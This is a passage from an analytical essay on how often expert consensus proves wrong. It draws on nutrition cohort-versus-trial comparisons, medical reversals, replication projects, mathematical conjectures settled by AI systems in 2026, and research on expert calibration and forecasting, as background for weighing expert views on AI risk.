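| Stadelmaier and colleagues, 2024 | 66 | 1.04 | 0.77 to 1.41 |
| Stadelmaier and colleagues, 2025 | 54 | 1.00 | 0.64 to 1.56 |

The averages are all very close to 1, but they aren't three independent results, because the 2025 team drew its pairs from the material of the two earlier studies.

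The prediction interval is the range in which the ratio for a new pair should fall about 95% of the time, and here it is wide. Suppose a cohort study finds that people who eat some food have a 20% lower risk of a disease, a risk ratio of 0.80. Multiplying by the ends of the 2025 interval gives 0.51 and 1.25, so a matching trial might show anything from a 49% lower risk to a 25% higher one. The average ratio of 1.00 means only that cohort studies erred about as much in one direction as in the other.

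Other figures from the 2025 study are also less reassuring than they first appear. The trial and the cohort study pointed in the same direction in 32 of the 54 pairs, but about 32 pairs would have matched even if the two sets of results had been unrelated, because 38 of the trials and 40 of the cohort studies leaned towards a benefit. Many of the true effects are probably close to zero, where chance determines whether a result leans towards benefit or harm. The study also reports high agreement in more than 80% of all its pairs, including those that measured things like body weight. But it counts agreement as high when the two results don't differ significantly, and a small trial with an imprecise result will rarely differ significantly from a cohort study.

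One explanation for the scatter is that the trials and cohort studies being compared often examine different things. In the 2021 study, the average ratio was 1.29 when the trials tested supplements and the cohort studies measured nutrient levels in people's bodies. Someone with plenty of vitamin D in their blood may spend more time outdoors, while the volunteers in a vitamin D trial may already have enough of it. A trial like that can show that the pills don't help without showing that the cohort study was wrong about who stays healthy. When both kinds of study looked at what people ate, the ratio was 0.98, with a prediction interval of 0.90 to 1.07. That result would be very good news for dietary advice, but the same comparison in 2024 gave a much wider interval of 0.62 to 1.39.

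The 2021 study modestly supports the long-standing advice on saturated fat. The ratios were 0.96 for deaths from all causes, 0.92 for deaths from cardiovascular disease and 0.88 for cardiovascular disease itself, so trials of eating less saturated fat gave slightly more favourable results than the cohort studies did. All three differences could be due to chance.

### How both pictures can be true

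Young and Karr's finding of complete failure and Schwingshackl's finding of close agreement can both be right because they answer different questions. Young and Karr started with claims, so in every case on their list researchers thought they had found something. Schwingshackl, Stadelmaier and their colleagues started with questions, including some whose answer was no. In one of the 2025 pairs, neither the trial nor the cohort study found that vitamin D affects breast cancer, which counts as agreement even though nobody had made a claim that could fail.

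How agreement is scored matters just as much. If a large cohort study gives a statistically significant risk ratio of 0.90 and a trial gives a non-significant 0.96, Young and Karr would count a failure. Yet the ratio of the two results is 1.07, which looks like near agreement. In the 2024 study, the average ratio was 1.04, but only 15 of the 79 pairs in the same data (19%) were concordant under a strict rule. That rule required both results to be significant and point the same way, or both to be non-significant and close to no effect.

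A small average error can also cancel out a small effect. If a cohort study finds an 8% lower risk and the true ratio is 1.09, the average from 2021, a trial will find no benefit. Many dietary effects are about that size.

Cohort studies disagree more with trials when they are selected for interesting results. When Schwingshackl and colleagues separated the pairs by what the cohort studies had found, the ratio was 1.12 where those studies suggested a benefit and 0.89 where they didn't. On average, the trials found weaker effects in both groups, so the two errors partly cancelled out in the overall figure. Some of this is unavoidable, because the studies with the most striking results are also the ones furthest from the truth by chance.

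Young and Karr's record is therefore the better guide to an exciting new claim about a vitamin, while the average ratio is better for judging a typical cohort result. Neither measures how often expert consensus fails, because a consensus usually rests on many studies.

### Nutrition compared with medicine

Cohort studies of diet seem no worse than other medical cohort studies. Stadelmaier and colleagues cite a comparison of 129 pairs on a wide range of medical questions, which found an average ratio of 1.04, the same as their own 2024 figure for nutrition.

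But nutrition researchers depend on such studies much more. If well-tested recommendations last longer in nutrition, as they do in cardiology, dietary advice should fail more often than medical advice on average, because less of it rests on trials. None of the nutrition studies here measured how often trials overturned official dietary advice, so this inference can't be checked against the medical reversal rates.

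Some nutrition researchers would reject the comparison. *A Fresh Look at Problem Areas in Research Methodology in Nutrition* argues that cohort studies can be as reliable as trials and may often be more so. Nutrition trials do have weaknesses. Those in the 2025 comparison ran for a median of about four years, against more than seven for the cohort studies, and volunteers don't always stick to a diet. But a good trial can add a lot, as it did for peanuts, where one gave a clear answer after decades of confident advice.

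Even trials don't always end support for a claim they contradict. Tatsioni (2007) found that medical papers still cited the supposed benefits of beta-carotene, a nutrient found in carrots, long after trials had contradicted them, and that the favourable papers didn't address the contrary evidence.

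## How often do other sciences and mathematics overturn what experts believed?

Most studies of medical reversals compare an older result with a newer one. Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), a group of French liver specialists, instead asked experts to rate the main conclusions of 474 articles on cirrhosis and hepatitis, spanning half a century. Their paper, *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, is the review of liver research that Ioannidis cites. The experts judged 285 conclusions (60%) still true in 2000, 91 (19%) obsolete and 98 (21%) false. Clough, in *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*, describes the obsolete group as "still true but obsolete", so about a fifth of the conclusions had turned out to be wrong, not the two fifths that were obsolete or false.

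The study also estimated that conclusions have a half-life of 45 years, which can't be worked out from the counts of medical reversals. If conclusions lapsed at a constant rate, about 1.5% of those remaining would lapse each year and 46% of the original total would survive for 50 years, but the survival curve fell to 26% by then. Only articles from 1950 or earlier were old enough to be followed for 50 years, so that end of the curve rests on little data.

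Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010), in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, had the same 474 conclusions rated again in 2009. At 1.5% a year, about 37 of the 285 true conclusions should have lapsed by then, but 284 were still considered true. Perhaps the older research was more fragile, or the raters were slow to change their minds. Either way, the result is a reason not to treat 1.5% a year as a constant of medical science. Conclusions also lasted longer when other scientists often cited the first author's papers, but this advantage disappeared once the team accounted for other factors.

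Claims that something works were the least likely to hold up. Among the randomised trials in the 2002 study, 14% of positive conclusions survived for 50 years, compared with 68% of negative ones. In intensive care, too, it was more common for a treatment that seemed to work to fail later than for one that seemed ineffective to prove effective.

### Physical constants

Physicists state an error range with each measurement, so we can use later, better measurements to check whether they judged their uncertainty correctly. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, plus or minus 4. The accepted value today is about 299,792, so Birge was off by four times his stated error.

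*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2012, first published in 1986) compared 27 measurements of the speed of light from 1875 to 1958 with the modern value. If the physicists had judged their errors correctly, only about 2% of the measurements should have missed by more than 2.3 standard deviations (the usual unit for the size of a measurement error). In fact, 11% did. That is only three measurements, but the paper also found more of these large misses than expected for other constants.

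*Not Normal* (2016), a much larger study, found the same problem in 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. Disagreements of more than five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as common as they would be if errors followed the bell curve scientists usually assume. Medical researchers judged their own uncertainty about as well as physicists did.

These physicists were still very close to the truth. Birge's value for the speed of light was off by less than 0.006%, but he was too sure of it. This record is a reason to widen the range around an expert's estimate.

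### Replication projects

In a replication project, researchers repeat many published experiments to see whether they get the same results. The best known is *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), in which the 270 researchers of the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the average effect was about half as large. About 50% of results in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with 25% in social psychology.

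Newer projects in other fields have also found that many results do not replicate. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a network of biomedical laboratories, reported on 47 experiments from Brazilian research. Between 15% and 45% replicated, depending on the criterion. SCORE, an American project whose main results appeared in 2026, tested 274 claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. About half of the papers replicated.

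Replication failure rates of about half may overstate how often experts in these fields are wrong, because experts don't necessarily believe every published result. Some of the projects checked whether researchers believed the results being tested. Before one team repeated 21 social science experiments from Nature and Science, it let researchers bet on which would replicate. The prices implied that about 63% would, and 13 of the 21 (62%) did. The bettors also predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes correctly. So researchers in the field already doubted many of the results that failed, even though leading journals had published them.

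Failed replications are therefore stronger evidence that journals publish unreliable findings than that expert consensus is unreliable. They are good reason to distrust a single striking study of AI risk, but less reason to distrust a view that many researchers still hold after seeing the evidence on both sides.

### From discarded theories to present ones

Philosophers have a broader argument for expecting experts to be wrong. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan listed a dozen theories that he considered successful in their day but that scientists later rejected. One was the caloric theory, which held that heat is a weightless fluid. No such fluid exists, but Pierre-Simon Laplace used the theory to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound. The pessimistic induction is the inference that scientists will also reject many of today's successful theories, since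 they rejected so many past ones.

Laudan guessed, without counting, that for every successful past theory that still seems to describe something real, one could find half a dozen that don't. As a base rate, that would mean six out of seven successful theories fail. But he chose his dozen examples because they had failed, so they show that a theory can make good predictions and still be badly wrong, not how often that happens.

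Most of the theories on Laudan's list also come from before 1900, while Ludwig Fahrbach (2011) estimates in *How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change* that about 80% of all scientific work has been done since 1950. The list is therefore a poor sample of science as a whole, although newer theories have also had less time to fail.

Mizrahi, who argues against relying on individual experts, took a random sample of 40 theories from reference works instead. Scientists still accepted 29, had abandoned 6 and were debating the other 5. The 15% abandonment rate is far below six in seven, but it is probably too low because modern reference works are more likely to include theories that people still use.

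Peter Vickers looks at individual claims rather than whole theories in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022). He argues that a claim is safe once at least 95% of the relevant scientists regard it as established fact, provided they form a large, international and diverse community. He says scientists have never overturned a claim that met this standard. He is more cautious about fundamental physics, where several very different theories may fit the same evidence.

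Vickers's rule is hard to test, because nobody polled scientists about most past claims. If a critic offers hormone therapy as a counterexample, since most doctors in the 1990s believed that it protected the heart, Vickers could reply that "most" may have been only 80%. American geologists overwhelmingly rejected continental drift until the 1960s, but some geologists in Britain and South Africa had defended it all along, so he could say that there was never an international consensus. Both replies may be correct. But anyone who looks for dissenters only after a claim has failed will usually find some, and the rule will never seem to fail.

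The true failure rate can be above zero even when a sample of claims contains no failures. If each claim independently has a chance p of being wrong, the chance that all n claims are right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until p reaches roughly 3/n. So if someone checked 30 claims and found no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 claims with no failures.

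Laudan and Vickers can both be right, because they considered different kinds of belief. Laudan's examples include caloric, a theory about what heat is made of. Vickers has in mind claims supported by many independent lines of evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Neither predictions of AI catastrophe nor their denials come close to the 95% agreement his rule requires, so we can't use his rule to establish either.

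### The mathematical conjectures of 2026

A proof settles whether a mathematical belief was wrong, whereas in the sciences someone has to judge whether a belief has failed. Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists had spent decades saying which unproved statements they expected to be true, and in 2026 AI systems settled many of those statements within a few months. Fortnow (2026) reported in *Open No More* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems in October alone.

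Several results went against what experts had expected. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each condition involves three yes-or-no variables and the task is to decide whether any set of answers satisfies all the conditions. ETH says that every method of solving it needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above zero. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. OpenAI's algorithm takes about

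2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough puzzles the exponent falls below cn for any c. That refutes ETH. It also refutes a stronger version called SETH, which says roughly that when the conditions are allowed to be longer, no method can do much better than trying all 2ⁿ sets of answers.

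Many experts were also wrong about how fast matrix multiplication can be. The school method multiplies two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n³ steps. Researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to eventually reach 2, which it can't go below because the answer contains n² numbers. In October, OpenAI published a method that achieves an exponent of 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can do better.

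Most experts thought that multiplying two n-digit whole numbers required about n log n steps, which the best known method achieved. A new method takes about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, though the number of 9s is approximate (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Aaronson, a computer scientist, doesn't expect anyone to use the similar new method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. These beliefs were definitely false, but relying on them would have made almost no practical difference.

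Aaronson was also surprised by the answer to a question that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. They asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any quantum operation if it had the right classical helper to consult. Most experts expected the answer to be no, but it is yes. Outside computer science, an OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the counterexample, announced in May, as the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

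Other results confirmed what experts believed. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line, which would mean that prime numbers are spread out about as regularly as possible. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove a more general version, with a computer-checked proof of 17.4 million lines. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that a few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though a computer can quickly check a proposed solution.

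The Unique Games Conjecture is also true. It implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard approximation is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. Aaronson writes that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, never doubted the conjecture, but many of her colleagues did. Because experts disagreed about the conjecture before it was proved, it isn't a good example of a confirmed consensus.

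| Claim | What experts thought before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Widely assumed, with some doubt | False |
| Matrix multiplication exponent is 2 | Many expected it | False |
| Multiplying whole numbers takes at least n log n steps | Widely believed | False |
| Some quantum operations stay hard even with a classical helper | Most expected it | False |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Divided | True |
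| Randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory | Never in serious doubt | True |
| VP ≠ VNP | Widely believed | True |
| Riemann hypothesis | Almost everyone believed it | True |

Half of these claims turned out to be false, but 50% isn't a reversal rate either, because these are famous results that people found worth discussing. The table is more useful for comparing the claims. The two that experts doubted least were both true, which fits Vickers's view that very strong agreement is stronger evidence than ordinary agreement, although two cases can't prove it.

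The evidence for the claims also differed. Mathematicians had checked trillions of zeros for the Riemann hypothesis and had proved a close analogue decades ago. Belief in ETH rested much more on the failure of clever people to find a fast algorithm. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), William Gasarch published notes from about two years earlier on why he believed P ≠ NP and two similar conjectures. His first reason for each was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, which he called worth noting but "not mathematical evidence".

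Experts were sometimes too optimistic about what was possible. They underestimated algorithms for 3-SAT and for multiplying whole numbers, but overestimated how fast matrix multiplication could become.

When a belief like ETH is overturned, the conclusions that depended on it aren't necessarily false. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes searching Facebook for 300 people who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and ETH implied that, in general, no method could be much faster. Researchers can no longer use ETH to argue this, but they haven't found a fast method either, so the search may still be as hard as they thought.

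### The odds experts gave beforehand

In hindsight, it is easy to exaggerate how sure people were, but some experts in this field had written their beliefs down. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams published a list of probabilities in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019). Three of the claims he considered are false, and he had given ETH a 70% chance of being true, SETH 25%, and a slightly narrower version of the table's claim that randomness helps computers with very little memory 5%.

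Williams leaned the right way on two of the three and the wrong way on ETH. That is a respectable record, since he had given ETH only 70%. But the three aren't independent tests. SETH implies ETH, so when ETH turned out to be false, SETH had to be false too. Williams also had special reason to doubt SETH, since he had disproved a stronger version of it in 2016.

Other experts had been less exact, but they hadn't treated these conjectures as facts. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in SETH or the Unique Games Conjecture, though computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. Beame's *CSE 599I Course Notes* (2024) called the idea that such problems take exponential time a reasonable conjecture. Counting the disproof of ETH as a reversal of something experts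 were sure of would therefore overstate their error.

Gasarch has polled researchers on P versus NP three times. The share who believed that P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. The question is still open, so nobody can yet check whether the majority is right. Fortnow wrote in December 2026 that he didn't expect AI to settle it soon.

The poll also measures how many experts believe P ≠ NP, while Williams's list estimates how likely it is to be true, at 80%. If 88% of experts believe a claim, each of them might be 60% sure or 99% sure. If they all rely on the same evidence, such as decades of failed attempts, polling more experts doesn't make the claim much more likely.

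Experts seem to have been worse at predicting when an answer would come. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls three guesses he made about when the Unique Games Conjecture would be proved. In 2006 he thought someone would prove it by 2011, and nobody did. In 2016 he guessed 2026, which was right. By January 2026 he expected it to take another 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI released a proof that October. He was right throughout that the conjecture was true and could be proved. Someone can understand a problem well and still misjudge how fast the tools for solving it will improve.

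### Why the share of counterexamples isn't a reversal rate

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and examined how the solved ones had been settled. Among the 300 most discussed, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results. They made up about a quarter of the results that people had produced over the previous decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples.

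A counterexample overturns a consensus only if experts had believed the conjecture, so these figures don't measure the share of mathematical beliefs that prove false. Some conjectures are open questions. Others have more doubters than believers, and a counterexample to one of those may be what experts expected.

A result can also prove experts wrong without being a counterexample. An algorithm refuted ETH, and a general proof showed that the matrix multiplication exponent isn't 2. Leech and colleagues classify most of the October results as general proofs, but that group includes disproofs of general statements. So the 79% in their count that weren't counterexamples don't all confirm a conjecture.

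Both shares cover only solved problems, so they have the same denominator problem as the medical trials. OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems to its model, which solved fewer than a tenth of them. If false conjectures are easier to settle than true ones, because a single counterexample can be enough, the solved problems will include too high a share of false ones. If AI systems are especially good at long proofs, the bias could go the other way.

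Measuring how often mathematicians' expectations are overturned would require a list of conjectures chosen in advance, with experts' odds for each. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, has such a list but not the odds. They chose 68 open Erdős problems and gave five AI systems the same budget to prove or disprove each one, partly because companies tend to announce successes and not failures. The best system solved 3%, or about two problems, which would be too few to estimate a reversal rate even if someone had recorded the experts' odds.

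## How well calibrated are experts when they state probabilities?

Unlike Ryan Williams, who published odds for open conjectures, most experts never attach numbers to their beliefs, and those who do rarely state enough of them to score. To measure calibration, researchers therefore give experts extra questions from their own field whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. In a study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts on food-borne illness had to say how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The analysts knew the answer was 200.

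In expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts, these calibration questions usually accompany questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea or what energy will cost in 2050. Asking them assumes that an expert whose ranges are too narrow for known quantities will probably make the same mistake with unknown ones.

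### Scoring an expert's ranges

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a method of scoring experts' answers. For each question, experts give three numbers instead of one best guess. They think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the lowest number (the 5th percentile), a 50% chance of falling below the middle one (the median) and a 95% chance of falling below the highest (the 95th percentile). The lowest and highest numbers form a 90% range.

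The three numbers divide all possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The analyst counts how many fell in each and measures the mismatch with a formula that appears in Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*:

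T = 2n × Σ s ln(s/p)

Here n is the number of questions, p is the expected share for an interval, s is the observed share, and the sum runs over the four intervals. An empty interval adds zero to the sum. The analyst converts T to a score between 0 and 1 using the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

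Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and the true value falls outside the 90% range on five of them:

| Interval | Expected share (p) | True values | Observed share (s) | s ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.05 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.538 |
| 5th percentile to median | 0.45 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.162 |
| Median to 95th percentile | 0.45 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.122 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.05 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.277 |

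The last column adds to 0.531. Multiplying by 2 × 10 gives T = 10.6, and the score is 0.014. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the analyst would reject the claim that this expert is well calibrated. An expert with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 would score 0.83, the highest possible score with ten questions.

With ten questions, the test can detect only large errors. An expert with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 would score 0.10 and pass, even though only six of the ten 90% ranges contained the true value. Nane and Cooke also acknowledge that the chi-square curve is a poor approximation with so few questions.

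An expert could easily pass a calibration test by giving very wide ranges, so the classical model also has an informativeness score, which rewards narrow ranges. Doubling this score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. To combine the experts' answers, the analyst weights each expert by the product of the two scores, and may give zero weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. In practice, calibration affects the weights more than informativeness does, because it varies much more between experts.

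### Most experts fail the test

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviews 49 studies since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions from their fields. About three quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. If all of them had been perfectly calibrated, only about one in twenty would be expected to score that low.

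Nane and Cooke examined 6,761 forecasts from the same studies and found that the true values were concentrated at the extremes of the experts' ranges or beyond them. The experts were often overconfident and rarely underconfident, like the physicists who measured the speed of light. But experts differed greatly. In an article for Resources, Cooke writes that some experts' 90% ranges contain the truth less than 10% of the time, while other experts' ranges are as reliable as stated.

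The test may be too harsh, however. It treats the questions as independent, and Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that they often aren't. One study included eight questions about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each for a different region. If terrorism had surged worldwide that year, that one surprise could have made an expert miss most of the eight. In Calleo's simulations with strongly related questions, the test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts.

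Calleo then rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies. By the usual method, 75.1% scored below 0.05. If the questions were equivalent to only half as many independent ones, 52.5% would score below 0.05. Nobody knows the right correction for most of these studies, but in three where the questions were clearly related, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to about 11 to 13 independent ones. So 75.1% is probably too high, but more than half of the experts would still score below 0.05 after a correction of that size.

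### Why a group can be accurate when its members aren't

Analysts can pool experts' answers by averaging the probabilities they give to each possible value. The pooled distribution was often fairly well calibrated, even when most of the experts were overconfident.

In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as the originals and which neither expert thinks is likely to contain the answer. Pooling the distributions instead spreads the probability between 0 and 11, with most of it near the two ends. The pooled range is wide because the experts disagree, and their disagreement is a sign of uncertainty that neither expert's own range reflected.

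Cooke and colleagues tested pooled expert forecasts on held-back calibration questions. Pools that weighted every expert equally scored 0.54 on average, and a perfect forecaster should average about 0.5. This is a surprisingly good result for groups in which most members fail calibration tests, but the test was weak. In a study with ten questions, they used eight to set the weights for a rival method and tested the pools on the other two. A pool that missed one of those two would still score about 0.19.

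Nane and Cooke scored the same kind of pool on all the questions and found an average of only 0.31, so the pools weren't perfectly calibrated. But only about one pool in twenty scored below 0.04, while three quarters of individual experts scored below 0.05. Pooling therefore removes much of the experts' overconfidence, though probably not all of it.

Pooling experts' estimates can't correct a mistake they all make. In Nane and Cooke's 2018 study of ice sheets, the true answer to one question was at or above the 95th percentile of the distributions given by 18 of the 20 experts. Across the study, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true values fell in the experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained only 2%.

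Agreement within a group isn't a reliable sign of accuracy. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, measured agreement in 40 expert panels by how often experts and their colleagues captured or missed the truth on the same questions. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues were better calibrated in panels that were accurate overall, but worse calibrated in inaccurate panels. Across all the panels, agreement had almost no relationship with calibration. To interpret agreement, we would first need to know whether the panel is accurate.

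### Should better forecasters count for more?

A pool, like a rain forecast, can be well calibrated without being useful. For the Salmonella question, the equally weighted pool had a median of 286 and a 90% range of 1 to 4,769. Weighting the experts by their scores gave a median of 230 and a range of 60 to 350. Both ranges contained the true value of 200, but the second would be much more helpful to a food inspector.

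This example is typical. In 42 of the 49 studies, performance-weighted pools had a higher combined score on the held-back questions than equally weighted pools. The performance-weighted pools were slightly less well calibrated, with an average of 0.43 against 0.54, but considerably more informative.

Earlier evidence for performance weighting was less convincing. Cooke's method had beaten equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that this comparison judged the results with the same questions and formula that had set the weights. Holding back some questions for testing avoids reusing the questions, but not the formula. The accuracy of the medians is a fairer measure, because Cooke's method doesn't reward experts for having a median close to the truth. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.46 times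 as large as using the median of an equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times as large as using the median of the best performance-weighted pool.

Some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least within one set of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the best experts were just lucky by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, which removes any consistent difference between experts. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average calibration score should have been above 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies. This happened in 20. The test doesn't show whether the same experts would still be better ten years later or on another subject.

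It can also be hard to identify the best experts from a short test. When Cooke and colleagues reweighted the ice sheet panel using different sets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the set.

### The trouble with best guesses

Much of this benefit disappears if experts give only a best guess. To compare guesses about different quantities, researchers divide the size of the error by the true value, so a guess of 600 when the truth is 200 has an error of 2. Most errors in these studies were modest, but a few were very large. Nane and Cooke report that the worst expert's average error was over a million.

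Errors like these have fat tails, meaning extreme values are so common that the average may never settle. Cooke plotted the running average of 10,189 expert errors and found that new extremes kept pushing it up. Some extremes come from dividing by a true value close to zero, which makes any error look huge. But the average error of averaged guesses also kept growing, even when he left out questions with true values below 0.1. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* found the same pattern in 73 data sets with over 169,000 estimates and forecasts.

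A few extreme estimates can make a simple average very inaccurate. On the Salmonella question, the average of the 48 medians was 533, more than two and a half times the true value. Over the 49 studies, averaged medians had a mean error of about 1,472, compared with 3.8 for the medians of equally weighted pools and 2.2 for the medians of performance-weighted pools.

Adding experts may not help. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that larger panels make averaged best guesses worse but improve calibration when the experts give full probability distributions. The correlations behind a similar finding in his 2025 paper were weak, so the case against averaging best guesses is stronger than the case against large panels.

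Cooke and colleagues also advise against mailing a questionnaire to many experts and hoping enough of them reply. In a structured elicitation, analysts select the experts, spend a long time making the questions precise, and interview the experts or supervise a group session. They also use the calibration questions to learn whose ranges to trust. A mailed survey usually includes none of these steps, which is a reason for caution about the well-known survey of AI authors. The respondents may be right, but their answers lack the evidence of calibration that a structured elicitation would supply.

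### Are political experts no better than chance?

The classical model tests ranges for quantities, but a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe is a probability for a single event. Philip Tetlock collected many single-event probabilities from political experts. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the project ran for almost 20 years, and most of the forecasts were for events within one to five years.

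In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject the claim that the project showed experts to be no better than chimps throwing darts. Yet people often summarise the result as showing that experts did no better than chance. The publicity for Gardner's *Future Babble*, for example, says that Tetlock proved the average expert to be no more accurate than a flipped coin.

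The book still found that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields who were forecasting the same events. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation from base rates when predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. But a base rate is much harder to beat than a coin flip. If governments fall in 10% of years, always saying 10% is far more accurate than always saying 50%, as a coin-flipper would. Collins similarly concludes from the book that experts forecast badly, other people forecast worse and simple algorithms do better than both.

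Later research also suggests that forecasting skill exists. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes four large tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock's team studied over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments like these. Tetlock and colleagues cite accuracy gains of 25% to 40% from selecting them, but only on short-range questions.

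### Forecasts over 25 years

A few of Tetlock's original questions looked much further ahead. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. Tetlock and colleagues were able to score the last of these forecasts in 2022.

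The study used slow-moving variables to give the forecasters a fair chance. Countries rarely acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders, and there are often signs when they might, whereas nobody could expect to name the US president 25 years ahead. Over 25 years, the change in question happened in 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases.

The team scored each forecast with the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. These are the average scores:

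| Years ahead | Nuclear experts | Others on nuclear | Nuclear base rate | Border experts | Others on borders | Border base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The base-rate columns show how someone would have done by giving every country the frequency that later occurred. This is a demanding benchmark because it requires knowing the future frequency. Experts on nuclear proliferation beat it at 10 and 25 years, and they also beat the well-educated generalists. For countries that went nuclear within 25 years, the experts had given an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from the generalists. For countries that didn't, the experts averaged 9% and the generalists 13%.

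Experts on borders had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb better than anyone understands what makes a country break up. That seems plausible, but they couldn't test it with only two topics. If they are right, expertise on AI systems might help more with questions about what the systems can do than with questions about how societies will respond.

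Experts overestimated how often some events would happen and underestimated others. Tetlock and colleagues had expected experts to exaggerate the dangers that make their own work important. Forecasters slightly overestimated nuclear proliferation, but the experts did so less than the generalists. When nuclear experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of proliferating, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Both groups underestimated how often borders would change.

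A badly calibrated forecaster can still get a good Brier score. Nane and Cooke illustrate this with two imaginary rain forecasters who each use ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with any forecast below 50% and on 99% of the days with any forecast above it. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but gets a much better Brier score than the first, because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones almost perfectly.

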